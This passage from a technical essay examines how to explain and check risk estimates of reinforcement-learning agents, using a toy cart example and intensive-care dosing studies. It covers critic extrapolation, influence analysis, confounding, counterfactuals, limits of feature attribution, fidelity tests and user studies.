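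A random agent would rarely leave such a gap. It brakes one time in three, so it has less than a 2% chance of never braking in ten visits to (1, 1). An agent that brakes there one time in twenty has a 60% chance. Trained agents and experienced doctors are more like the second agent because they mostly repeat the actions they prefer.

### False safety from untried actions

A risk critic tends to err in the other direction when it extrapolates to actions that nobody tried.

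Suppose the log comes from a driver who always braked at speed 2 and held the cart's speed only when that was harmless. The log shows that braking in (1, 2) ends in a fall, but it has no example of holding there. Because every logged hold was harmless, the network may give holding in (1, 2) a risk of 0. A critic that estimates the best-action risk takes the minimum over the actions, so it would also give (1, 2) a risk of 0, even though that state is a dead end. Training then passes the error back to any move that leads into (1, 2).

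If the critic is right about the other seven states around (3, 1), a linear fit to its estimates gives speed a *negative* weight.

| Source of the risk labels | Weight of distance | Weight of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Log without braking at (1, 1) | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Critic that rates (1, 2) as safe | −0.33 | −0.08 |

Someone who trusted the last row would conclude that going faster is slightly safer.

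Taking a minimum makes this kind of error systematic. If all 25 treatments carry a true risk of 0.5 for a patient, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will average about 0.3, because the minimum selects the treatment whose risk the critic has most underestimated. Fatemi and colleagues expect this bias in their own networks and note that it produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. They base their flags for a patient's state on the median treatment partly to avoid extreme errors. But the median reduces these errors only in the flags, since training still uses the best estimated treatment, and they concede that extrapolation is probably still occurring.

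The conservative penalty that Killian and colleagues added replaces some of this false safety with false danger, which can also distort the feature weights.

### Which records does an estimate rest on?

One way to find fragile estimates is to remove a record and see what changes. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, do this for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would perform from a log that another policy produced. They define the influence of a transition j as

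I_j = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

where v̂ is the estimated value of the policy and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without that transition. Dividing the size of I_j by the size of v̂ gives a percentage. They also define the influence of one transition on the value of a single state and action, which is the version that a local explanation of risk would need.

Refitting the model once per transition would take far too long, so they derive exact formulas for several estimators. In the simplest, the value of a state and action is the average over similar logged transitions. If there are N of these, with an average of q, then removing one whose own target is y shifts the average by

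(q − y) / (N − 1)

plus any effect that arrives through later states. A transition therefore matters most when it has few neighbours and an unusual outcome. It must also agree with what the evaluated policy would do, since otherwise the estimate never uses it.

The analysis has three possible outcomes. If no transition's influence exceeds a chosen threshold (5% in the experiments), the estimate appears reliable, though Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could still fail in other ways. If some transitions exceed it, an expert judges whether each is typical of what happens after that action in that state. But if an influential transition leads to a state where the log has nothing similar to the policy's next action, the policy can't be evaluated from this log, and no expert is needed to determine this.

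One test of the method used a simulator of tumour growth and a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With less data, it flagged a sequence that ended where the log had no further data, and the error was 38%. In two noisier cases, it flagged transitions for review. The error was 8% in the case where these looked like normal responses to treatment, and 23% in the case where they were extreme outliers. The verdicts matched the errors in all four cases, but four chosen examples can't show how often they would match in general.

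The hospital test used intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The evaluation log had 6,863 transitions from 346 stays, and the policy recommended the action clinicians had taken most often in the 50 most similar states. Six transitions exceeded the influence threshold. One had an influence of 29%. It showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise alert and stable. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. After the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. In another transition, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp.

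One doubtful reading out of thousands could move an estimate by 29%, which is good evidence that such checks are worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that the corrected estimate was more accurate, because nobody knows the policy's true value. An expert who removes whatever looks odd may also remove real but rare events, which matter most in a study of risk.

Rare failures cause another problem if the method is applied to a risk critic. Suppose ten similar patients received a treatment and one died. The estimated risk is 0.1, and removing the death changes it by (0.1 − 1)/9 = −0.1, to zero, so this single record has an influence of 100%. With a threshold of 5%, every death is flagged when fewer than about 20 similar patients died. A long list of flags would accurately reflect how little data the log contains, but a doctor could need a long time to review it.

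Removing one line at a time also misses duplicates. If a faulty sensor produced the same wrong reading twice, deleting either copy may change little because the other remains. Influence can be measured only for records that exist, so no deletion in the altered cart log would reveal the missing attempt to brake at (1, 1). The rule about missing neighbours can find such a gap, but only when an influential transition leads into it.

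A run's influence also depends on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three estimators that reweight whole runs to the same cancer data, the five most influential runs were different for each. An influence check that finds no problems with one risk model therefore doesn't guarantee that another model fitted to the same log has none.

### Attributing a decision to past runs

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, remove whole groups of runs to find which group a trained agent's decision depends on. Their method works for a policy trained on a fixed log.

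1. A sequence model turns each run, or each short piece of a long run, into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar runs. Some of the clusters have a recognisable meaning, such as "falling into the lava".
3. The method also computes one summary vector for the whole log and one for the log without each cluster.
4. It trains a new policy on each reduced log, with everything else unchanged.
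5. For the state in question, it finds the new policies whose action differs most from the original one. Among these, it picks the one whose reduced log is closest to the full log, and attributes the decision to the cluster missing from it.

The last step looks for the smallest change to the data that changes the decision. In a small grid world with 60 runs in ten clusters, all the attributions went to three clusters, which contained information about reaching goals and avoiding lava. Some of the runs to which a decision was attributed never came near the state where it was made, so looking up similar states in a log can miss the experience that shaped a policy.

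The results for Seaquest, a submarine video game, are less convincing. Removing any one of the eight clusters changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states. Step 5 can therefore hardly use the action to tell the clusters apart, and its choice probably depends mostly on the distance between the logs. The published figures are consistent with this. The two clusters whose removal changed the log's summary least received 31% and 26% of the attributions, while the three whose removal changed it most received 3% to 5% each. Policies trained without either of the two most frequently chosen clusters also had slightly higher estimated values than the original. A useful control would be to retrain on the full log with a different random seed and count how many actions change.

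Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the grid world which run best explained an action. Participants chose the method's answer 70% of the time. The researchers treat the other 30% as cases where people failed to identify what influenced the agent, but the method could have been wrong. In a second task, nine of the ten picked one of the attributed runs as relevant, but participants picked another attributed run no more often than a random one. The researchers acknowledge that no established benchmark exists for such attributions.

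To trace a risk estimate, rather than a decision, back to the logged data, one could retrain the risk critic with one cluster left out at a time and compare the estimates for the current state. This would work no matter who chose the logged actions, because the critic is always trained on the log, even when the explained policy isn't.

It is harder to trace a decision back to training records when the agent learned by trial and error, because its early experience also shaped what it did next and therefore which records came later. Deleting an early run from the log doesn't remove its effect on those later records. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by examining one round of training at a time, during which the data are fixed. It scores each record by how closely the record's effect on the network's weights aligns with a chosen goal, such as making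 a certain action more likely. In a small grid world, the most harmful records tended to be those where the agent's estimate of an action's advantage was badly wrong, often with the wrong sign. The scores don't cover a record's influence on later rounds.

### When treatment looks dangerous

Even a complete, error-free log can mislead, because a feature can be correlated with danger without causing it. For example, doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, so heavier drug use can be correlated with death even if the drugs didn't cause it.

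In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, yet patients who received it died almost twice as often. A model that predicted death only from whether a patient received the drug would give the drug a large positive weight. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor, here severity, affects both the treatment and the outcome, so the association between them differs from the treatment's effect on the outcome.

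If the log records severity, we can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. Weighting the two severity groups equally gives a risk of 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it. But if the doctor judged severity from the colour of the patient's skin and never wrote it down, the log contains only the combined figures in the bottom row. Logging more such patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

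The sepsis study has a pattern of this kind. Fatemi and colleagues report that doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply just as the estimated values began to fall, hours before the first warning flag. They suggest that the choice of treatment may help push patients into dead ends, but the same pattern would appear if doctors were responding to deterioration they had noticed. They reject the idea that survivors and non-survivors were inherently different, because the two groups had very similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before that point. This similarity is some evidence, but it can't rule out a difference that doctors saw and nobody recorded.

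Adding features can also make an explanation misleading. If a drug works by raising blood pressure, a model that also receives the later blood pressure reading may attribute no effect to the drug, because the drug makes no further difference once the pressure is known.

### Predicting, causing and acting

Davoodi and Komeili define the direction of risk causally, as one in which changing the state increases the risk. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that the linear fit finds features "correlated to the overall risk". For example, if the cart had a dashboard light that came on at speed 2, the light could be correlated with the risk without increasing it.

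With the full log and the same eight states around (3, 1), the least-squares weights are

distance −0.25, speed 0, light +0.5

The explanation attributes all the risk to the light and none to speed. The light predicts falls well because both states where it is on are risky, and because it switches on at the top speed, it fits the labels better than a straight line in speed does. This happens even though the model includes speed and the log has no gaps. An engineer who followed this explanation would remove the bulb, which would not prevent falls.

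A feature can play three different roles, and a weight doesn't distinguish them.

| Feature | Predicts a fall | Changing it alone would change the risk | The agent can improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard light | Yes | No | No, switching it off does nothing |
| Distance | Yes | Yes | No, the cart has no reverse gear |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes, by braking |

Prediction is enough for an alarm, since someone should look at the cart if the light is on. Explaining why the cart is in danger requires knowing the causes, and advising the driver requires knowing which causes an action can change. Knowing that a feature is actionable is not enough. A driver can imagine switching off a light, and a doctor can imagine withholding a drug, but that doesn't show that the light or the drug causes the risk.

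The effects of actions are usually easier to learn from a log than the effects of features. Doctors can't set a patient's blood pressure directly, but they can give a drug, and the log records what followed. If the log also contains every reason for giving the drug, and some similar patients didn't receive it, comparing the two groups gives the drug's effect. A random agent always meets the first condition because its choices don't depend on anything missing from the log, so its log is unusually good for explanation as well as coverage. With hospital records, the first condition has to be assumed because it can't be confirmed from the records alone.

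### What would have happened otherwise?

After a patient dies, people may ask whether the patient would have lived under a different treatment. This is a *counterfactual* question, about what a different action would have led to for someone whose outcome is already known. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) sets out what is needed to answer it. An *intervention* question is about future outcomes, such as how likely patients like this one are to survive if doctors give them the drug.

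The method uses a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a hidden random term U. It infers which values of U are consistent with what happened, changes the action, and reruns the functions with those values. The original cart's moves involve no chance, so the answer comes straight from the table of moves. A cart that accelerated from (3, 1) and fell would have stopped at (3, 0) if it had braked.

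When outcomes depend partly on chance, even perfect data do not determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a large randomised trial shows that 60% of patients survive with a drug and 50% without it. If the drug never harms anyone, 83% (50/60) of those who survived with it would have survived anyway. If it saves some patients and kills others, the share could be as low as 17% with exactly the same trial results.

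The assumption that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse is a case of *monotonicity*, which is enough to determine the counterfactual probabilities when there are two treatments and two outcomes. States in a decision process have many possible successors, so Oberst and Sontag propose a broader condition, *counterfactual stability*. Under this condition, the outcome may switch from i to j only if the new action made j more likely relative to i.

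In their example, changing the action leaves the probability of outcome 2 at 0.25, lowers that of outcome 3 from 0.30 to 0.25, and raises that of outcome 4 from 0.20 to 0.50. Under one model that fits these numbers, an observed outcome 2 would have become a 3, even though the new action makes 3 less likely. The condition rules this out but allows a switch to 4. They then construct a model that always satisfies the condition. It adds independent random noise to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. To replay an episode, it keeps noise consistent with what happened and changes only the probabilities.

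This lets a doctor compare a recorded stay with the one the model projects under another policy, and look for implausible benefits. In a synthetic sepsis environment, such comparisons exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that standard off-policy evaluation had rated too highly. But the method needs discrete states and an accurate model of their transitions, so gaps and confounding in the log would carry over to the projected stays. It also needs the stability condition, an assumption about how chance works that seems reasonable but that no data can test.

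Much of the explanation of risk doesn't require the stronger assumption about the hidden mechanism. When the model of the transitions is right, every version of the mechanism gives the same average outcome for a new policy, and the versions differ only in which patients benefit. A doctor who wants to know what would lower a living patient's risk is asking an intervention question, which doesn't require the assumption either. It is needed to assign blame or credit in a case that has already ended.

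### Why an attribution may not show what a change would do

Using Shapley values to predict the effect of a change would be difficult even if the log were complete and unconfounded. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider only what the model would do if a feature changed, and prove that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing.

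The family consists of methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference states. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

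Two invented risk critics use only blood pressure, and both give a patient with a reading of 65 a risk of 0.3. Near 65, a higher pressure lowers the first critic's estimate and raises the second's. Their estimates also differ far from 65, but both average 0.2 over the reference patients. Completeness therefore requires blood pressure's share to be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for both critics, so the share can't be used to tell whether a higher pressure would raise or lower the estimate. By linearity, the same argument applies to models with several features.

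Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the critic's risk rises or falls with a feature. The user has a lowest chance of being right across all critics whose risk rises with the feature, and another across all critics whose risk falls. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The result depends on two conditions.

- The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some reference states must lie outside the range of changes in question. Blood pressure easily meets this. The cart's speed, with only three possible values, doesn't.
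- The class of possible models must be rich enough to behave one way near the current state and another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are, but linear models aren't, and for them these attributions do identify the effect of a change.

This worst-case result shows that the attribution can't guarantee the answer without further knowledge of the critic, though it may still be right for any particular critic. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. For a family of simple one-feature curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

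They also trained networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested how well each feature's attribution predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Hospital measurements are tabular, so these results favour gradients and LIME over SHAP and integrated gradients for predicting the effect of changing a measurement, but none of the networks was a risk critic.

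The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient doesn't depend on distant reference states, and it always describes the model correctly for a small enough change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the model again and comparing the outputs. They give a formula for how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. When one feature moves by up to 5%, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output. When ten features change together, it takes about 20,000 runs.

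Running a critic 20,000 times takes little compute, but it only shows how the critic behaves, not what would happen to the cart or the patient. For example, raising only the speed at (3, 1) gives (3, 2), which is an unreachable state. The critic may be extrapolating there, and repeating the evaluation wouldn't make its output any better supported.

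## How can a local explanation of risk be checked?

Anyone who acts on an explanation such as "the cart is in danger because of its speed" relies on four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Meaning | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The risk estimate is right | Far more or far fewer failures follow than the estimate predicts |
| Fidelity | The explanation matches the estimate | Changing a heavily weighted feature hardly changes the estimate |
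| Effect | The named features affect risk in the world | Changing the feature in the real system leaves the failure rate as it was |
| Usefulness | People decide better with the explanation | People without it decide just as well |

An explanation can be accurate and faithful but still fail on effect and usefulness, as the cart with the dashboard light shows. With a complete log, its risk marks are correct and the linear model separates risky nodes from safe ones, but the explanation attributes the risk to the light instead of the speed.

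### Changing the inputs to test fidelity

Most fidelity tests change some of a model's inputs and measure how the output changes. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, changing the top ones should affect the output most. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that includes tests like this for explanations of an agent's actions. The tests change the k features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest, in one of two ways, and combine the results over all values of k.

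- *Masking* replaces the features with a reference value such as 0. The score is how often the agent still chooses the same action. It should be low after masking important features and high after masking unimportant ones.
- *Noise* shifts the features by small random amounts. The score is the average change in the network's output, which should be high for important features and low for unimportant ones.

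A test of risk explanations would use the risk estimate as the output. Xiong and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers. This table shows three of the methods on Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole and the state has four features.

| Method | Same action, important masked | Same action, unimportant masked | Change from noise, important | Change from noise, unimportant |
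|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, the benchmark team's own method, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. It came first in seven of the eight masking comparisons across the four games. However, adding noise to its "unimportant" features changed the Cart Pole agent's output more than adding noise to its "important" ones. LIME scored well with noise, but masking its "unimportant" features had more effect than masking its "important" ones.

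Xiong and colleagues blame the uncertainty that noise introduces and the weak theory behind such perturbations. Another possible reason is that the two tests measure different things. The linear fit for the cart at (3, 1), 0.5 − 0.25d + 0.25v, shows how this can happen. The table gives the size of the change in estimated risk when one feature changes.

| Change to the feature | Distance | Speed |
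|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replace it with its average | 0.375 | 0 |
| Shift it by 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Explanations of the same model can rate distance as three times as important as speed, equally important, or the only one of the two that matters. For this model, the Shapley values gave speed a share of 0 because the cart's speed is average, while the direction of risk gave the two features equal weight. Testing the explanations by replacing a feature with its average favours the Shapley values, while testing them with small shifts favours the direction of risk. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but they answer different questions, so a fidelity score is only useful if the test matches the question.

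Zero is a particularly bad reference value for risk. A distance of 0 means that the cart has fallen, not that the distance is unknown. A blood pressure of 0 has the same problem.

The published scores are also slightly inflated, because Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both by signed value and by absolute value and reported whichever result was better. Even so, six of the seven methods failed the masking test on Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. Masking the features they ranked as unimportant changed the action more often than masking those they ranked as important. Failures in a log can be much rarer than one in ten, so a similar benchmark for risk could be even harder.

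The benchmark also measures stability, defined as the largest relative change in an explanation per relative change in the input. On Cart Pole, this ranged from 13.7 for integrated gradients to about 54 for two perturbation methods. Lower values are better, but a method that always gave speed as the cause would score a perfect 0. A correct explanation must sometimes change abruptly, for example when a cart crosses the middle of a platform with an edge on each side.

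A method's score can depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the method. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using ordinary classifiers instead of agents. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. One fidelity measure works in much the same way, and feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1 on it, where 1 is perfect. Pereira and colleagues suspect that this similarity inflated the result. The three methods scored almost the same on a measure that removes features in order of importance.

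Cheng and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning commonly remove the features identified as critical in an explanation and measure how much worse the agent performs. This tests whether the agent needs those features, but it provides little evidence about whether the risk estimate depends on them. It also requires running the agent, which someone with only a log can't do.

### Impossible inputs and the choice of states

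Perturbation tests can feed a model inputs that the real system could never produce. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring or masking part of a game's screen is inconsistent with the process that draws the screen, so the network's response may not be well defined. A test on such inputs can give an explanation a high score for matching the model's arbitrary outputs. For example, an explanation that attributes the risk at (3, 1) to speed would score well on the earlier critic that wrongly gave the unreachable state (3, 2) a risk of 1.

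The tester can instead compare pairs of logged states. For the cart, the weights predict that risk rises by 0.25 from (3, 1) to (2, 1), and the tester can check whether the critic's two estimates differ by about that much. Both states occurred, so the critic doesn't have to extrapolate. However, features that always change together in the log remain hard to separate.

Even with realistic inputs, the score depends on which states the tester samples. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) distinguishes three sets of states for testing a readable copy of an agent: those the original visits, those the copy visits when it is in control, and those someone considers interesting. The copy's small mistakes can lead it into situations the original never encounters, so these samples can give quite different scores.

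Suppose an explanation of the cart's best-action risk says that speed 2 is dangerous and lower speeds are safe. In the estimate, only (1, 2) is dangerous among the nine states short of the edge. The explanation therefore agrees with the estimate in seven of the nine states (78%), but in only one of the three states at speed 2 (33%). For a driver who never exceeds speed 1, it agrees 100% of the time, so a poor explanation would get a perfect score on a log from careful drivers. Reporting fidelity separately for each level of estimated risk helps, because an average over the whole log mostly reflects states in which little can go wrong.

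In an example from Bewley's own research, decision trees imitated driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the actions on unseen test data, yet medium-sized ones were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. Almost perfect agreement on sampled states evidently didn't guarantee that a tree would drive like the policy it imitated.

### Tests with a known answer

If a tester knows each feature's true contribution in advance, they can compare the explanation with it directly, without perturbation. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 artificial models that are sums of separate terms, so each term's value is its true contribution. When a term combined two features, Carmichael and Scheirer compared its value with the total that the explanation assigned to both features.

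SHAP was the most accurate method, but every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on four real datasets. They measured error as the cosine distance between the true and explained contributions, which is 0 when their proportions match exactly. SHAP's average error was at most 0.05, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. The test may understate SHAP's error. SHAP's shares describe departures from an average, so the test adds the average true contribution back before scoring them, which gives SHAP part of the correct answer.

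They also checked whether an explanation whose shares add up to nearly the right prediction has the right shares. Often it did not, since errors in individual shares can cancel out in the total. The rank correlation between the accuracy of the total and the accuracy of the shares ranged from 0.2 to 1, but each correlation is rough because it covered at most five methods.

A known model is enough to test an explanation's fidelity, but testing whether it captures a feature's true effect also requires a known environment. The cart is one such environment, and any method that attributes risk to the dashboard light fails the test. Someone could generate thousands of similar problems with useless sensors, walls, missing actions and hidden causes, then compute the true effect of every feature. A method that succeeds on these problems might still fail in a hospital, but there is little reason to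 trust one there if it fails on them.

### Interventions in a simulator

If nobody knows the answer in advance, a simulator can often provide it. The tester puts the system in a state, changes one feature and counts the failures. For example, under a policy that always brakes, the cart with unreliable brakes falls in 4% of runs from (2, 1). Raising the speed by 1 increases this to 36%, and raising the distance by 1 reduces it to 0.8%.

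A hundred runs from each state would easily reveal the effect of speed. The effect of distance would take longer to detect, even in simulation, because failures are rare. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 0.8% rate requires about 350 runs from each state.

Atrey and colleagues used interventions to test claims researchers had based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent. They searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In 40 of the claims, researchers proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

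They then tested three hypotheses in Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers edit the state of the game directly.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The map brightly highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim through it. If so, the highlighting should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, its strength varied with the gap's position.

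In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the score on the screen. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance by different amounts, but the highlighting barely changed, so its brightness didn't show how much performance depended on the displayed score.

The third hypothesis was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. The evidence for this over 1,000 frames was weak. For one of the five enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness was −0.275, so the enemy was somewhat brighter when it was near. An analyst with only a log would have seen this correlation. When the researchers moved the enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028.

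These experiments covered one type of agent in two games, and they examined the agent's choices, not its risk. But the procedure also works for risk if the claim is precise enough to test. "Speed is important" is too vague, but a simulation could disprove the claim that one more unit of speed raises the chance of a fall by at least 10 percentage points if the cart at (2, 1) always brakes.

An intervention can also change more than the tester intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving a walking robot's leg forward also moves its centre of mass, so if the robot fell more often, that wouldn't show that the leg's angle was the cause. A simulator fitted to the log wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would have the same gaps and confounding as the log.

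Developers can occasionally test an explanation by fixing the fault it points to and seeing whether the policy's behavior improves. Xiong and colleagues describe game bots that attacked twice when they should have followed the first attack with a special skill. The explanation showed that the game had marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug that made the game treat the bot as airborne. Once they fixed it, the bots learned the right combination. This is good evidence for one explanation, though developers are more likely to publish a success than a false lead.

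### How well did people understand xSRL?

xSRL, the method that attaches a risk critic's estimates to a graph of clustered states, has undergone both a fidelity test and a large user study. For the fidelity test, Shefin and colleagues recorded about 2,000 time steps for each of several agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One was an ordinary agent, which they tested alone and under an attack that forced it to take harmful actions. The other three had some form of protection, and the table lists them by the names of their safety methods.

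| Agent | Error in risk | Error in task reward | Actions predicted correctly | Task or safety policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary, under attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 42.8% | – |
| Ordinary, no attack | 44.5% | 30.4% | 63.4% | – |
| RRL-MF | 48.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | 32.4% | – |

The paper's introduction reports a risk error below 33.5%, but only AdvExRL meets that figure. The graph also predicted only about a third of the protected agents' actions. RRL-MF's 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because its task policy made most of the decisions, so a graph that always predicted "task policy" would also do well. The risk errors compare the graph's values with the critic's, so they measure fidelity to the critic. A graph that copied the critic perfectly would have an error of 0 even if the critic were wrong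 about the obstacles.

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 participants, some from their university's students and the rest through an online recruitment service. They divided the participants into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanation types and three protected agents. One type gave only the estimated risk and task reward at particular moments, another gave only the graph, and xSRL gave the graph with both estimates added. They chose the moments from the states with the highest estimated risk.

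Everyone watched three videos, in which the agent succeeded without an attack, failed under attack, and succeeded under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why it would do so, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Unsafe agents (attacked, no protection) | Safe agents (attacked, protected) |
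|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL (both) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Risk and reward values alone did worst in both columns. Adding them to the graph did not improve accuracy for unsafe agents, the ones people most need to understand. For safe agents, it improved accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 270, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Shefin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results confirm the advantage of combining the values with the graph.

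Those ten answers seem to come almost entirely from one agent. In the breakdown by agent, the graph alone scores 80% for AdvExRL, 40.2% for RRL-MF and 73.3% for SQRL. These figures average 64.5%, which doesn't match the 73.7% in the main table. If the other numbers are right, the RRL-MF figure should be about 67.8%. In that case, xSRL gained one correct answer for AdvExRL and ten for RRL-MF, and lost one for SQRL.

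Participants were also asked which of two agents was safer. On average, 70% chose correctly with the values alone, 84% with the graph and 81% with xSRL. The lowest result, 40%, was for people who saw only the values for AdvExRL, the agent whose risk the graph had reproduced most accurately. This is consistent with guessing in a group of 30, but it suggests that people can't always tell which agent to trust from a faithful risk value.

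The study shows fairly convincingly that a graph helps people more than isolated numbers do. It can't show how much any of the explanations helped, because no group watched the videos without an explanation. It also tested how well participants understood an agent, but they never had to decide whether to stop it or let it continue.

### Doctors and dosing advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied actual decisions, but for patients shown on a screen. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for septic patients from the MIMIC-III records. The AI advice in the study came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and suggests a dose of each drug for every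 state.

Each doctor saw 16 cases, the first four for practice. In each of the other 12, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data along with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses and an explanation. The researchers could then compare doses for the same patient across the four conditions. The table shows how far the average dose moved from the average that doctors chose with the patient's data alone.

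| Extra information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice clearly influenced doctors, but the explanation did not add to its influence. Doctors took about as long with the explanation as without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.2 and senior doctors at 2.0. These ratings didn't predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so asking doctors whether an explanation helps is a poor substitute for observing what they prescribe.

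The weak result may be partly due to the type of explanation, which listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the typical patient in the assigned state. This explains why the AI put the patient in that state, but not why the dose was suitable or what made the patient's condition dangerous. Several doctors said the features didn't seem physiologically plausible. An explanation of risk might do better, but this experiment gives no direct evidence that it would.

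A larger shift would not have proved the explanations useful either. The cases had no agreed correct dose, so the researchers could measure influence on dosing but not whether dosing improved. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier non-medical experiment in which both good and poor explanations made people more likely to follow AI advice, which is dangerous when the advice is wrong.

Newer studies therefore include advice that doctors ought to reject. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a physical simulation with six patient scenarios and both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. Doctors changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Those whose initial doses were unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe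 explainable AI* (2024) describes a similar set-up with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. In a pilot, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels, so the labels are a reasonable standard for judging decisions.

Another way to measure improvement is to ask experts for a reference dose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) gave eight clinicians the records of 40 patients and compared the insulin doses they chose under three conditions: without AI, after seeing the AI's doses, and after seeing the AI's doses with explanations. A decision counted as agreeing with the expert panel if it changed the dose in the same direction and differed by no more than 20%. This design can separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the advice, but eight clinicians are too few to show how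 much results vary between doctors.

### What a log alone can check

Many people who need an explanation of risk have neither a simulator nor permission to experiment. Their most direct check of accuracy is *calibration*, which compares predicted risks with outcomes in episodes the model never saw. The tester sets aside all the data from some patients, because readings from the same stay resemble each other, and groups these patients by estimated risk. If 100 patients each have an estimated risk of 10%, about ten should die. Anything from 4 to 16 deaths would be consistent with chance, so the check is weak for small groups.

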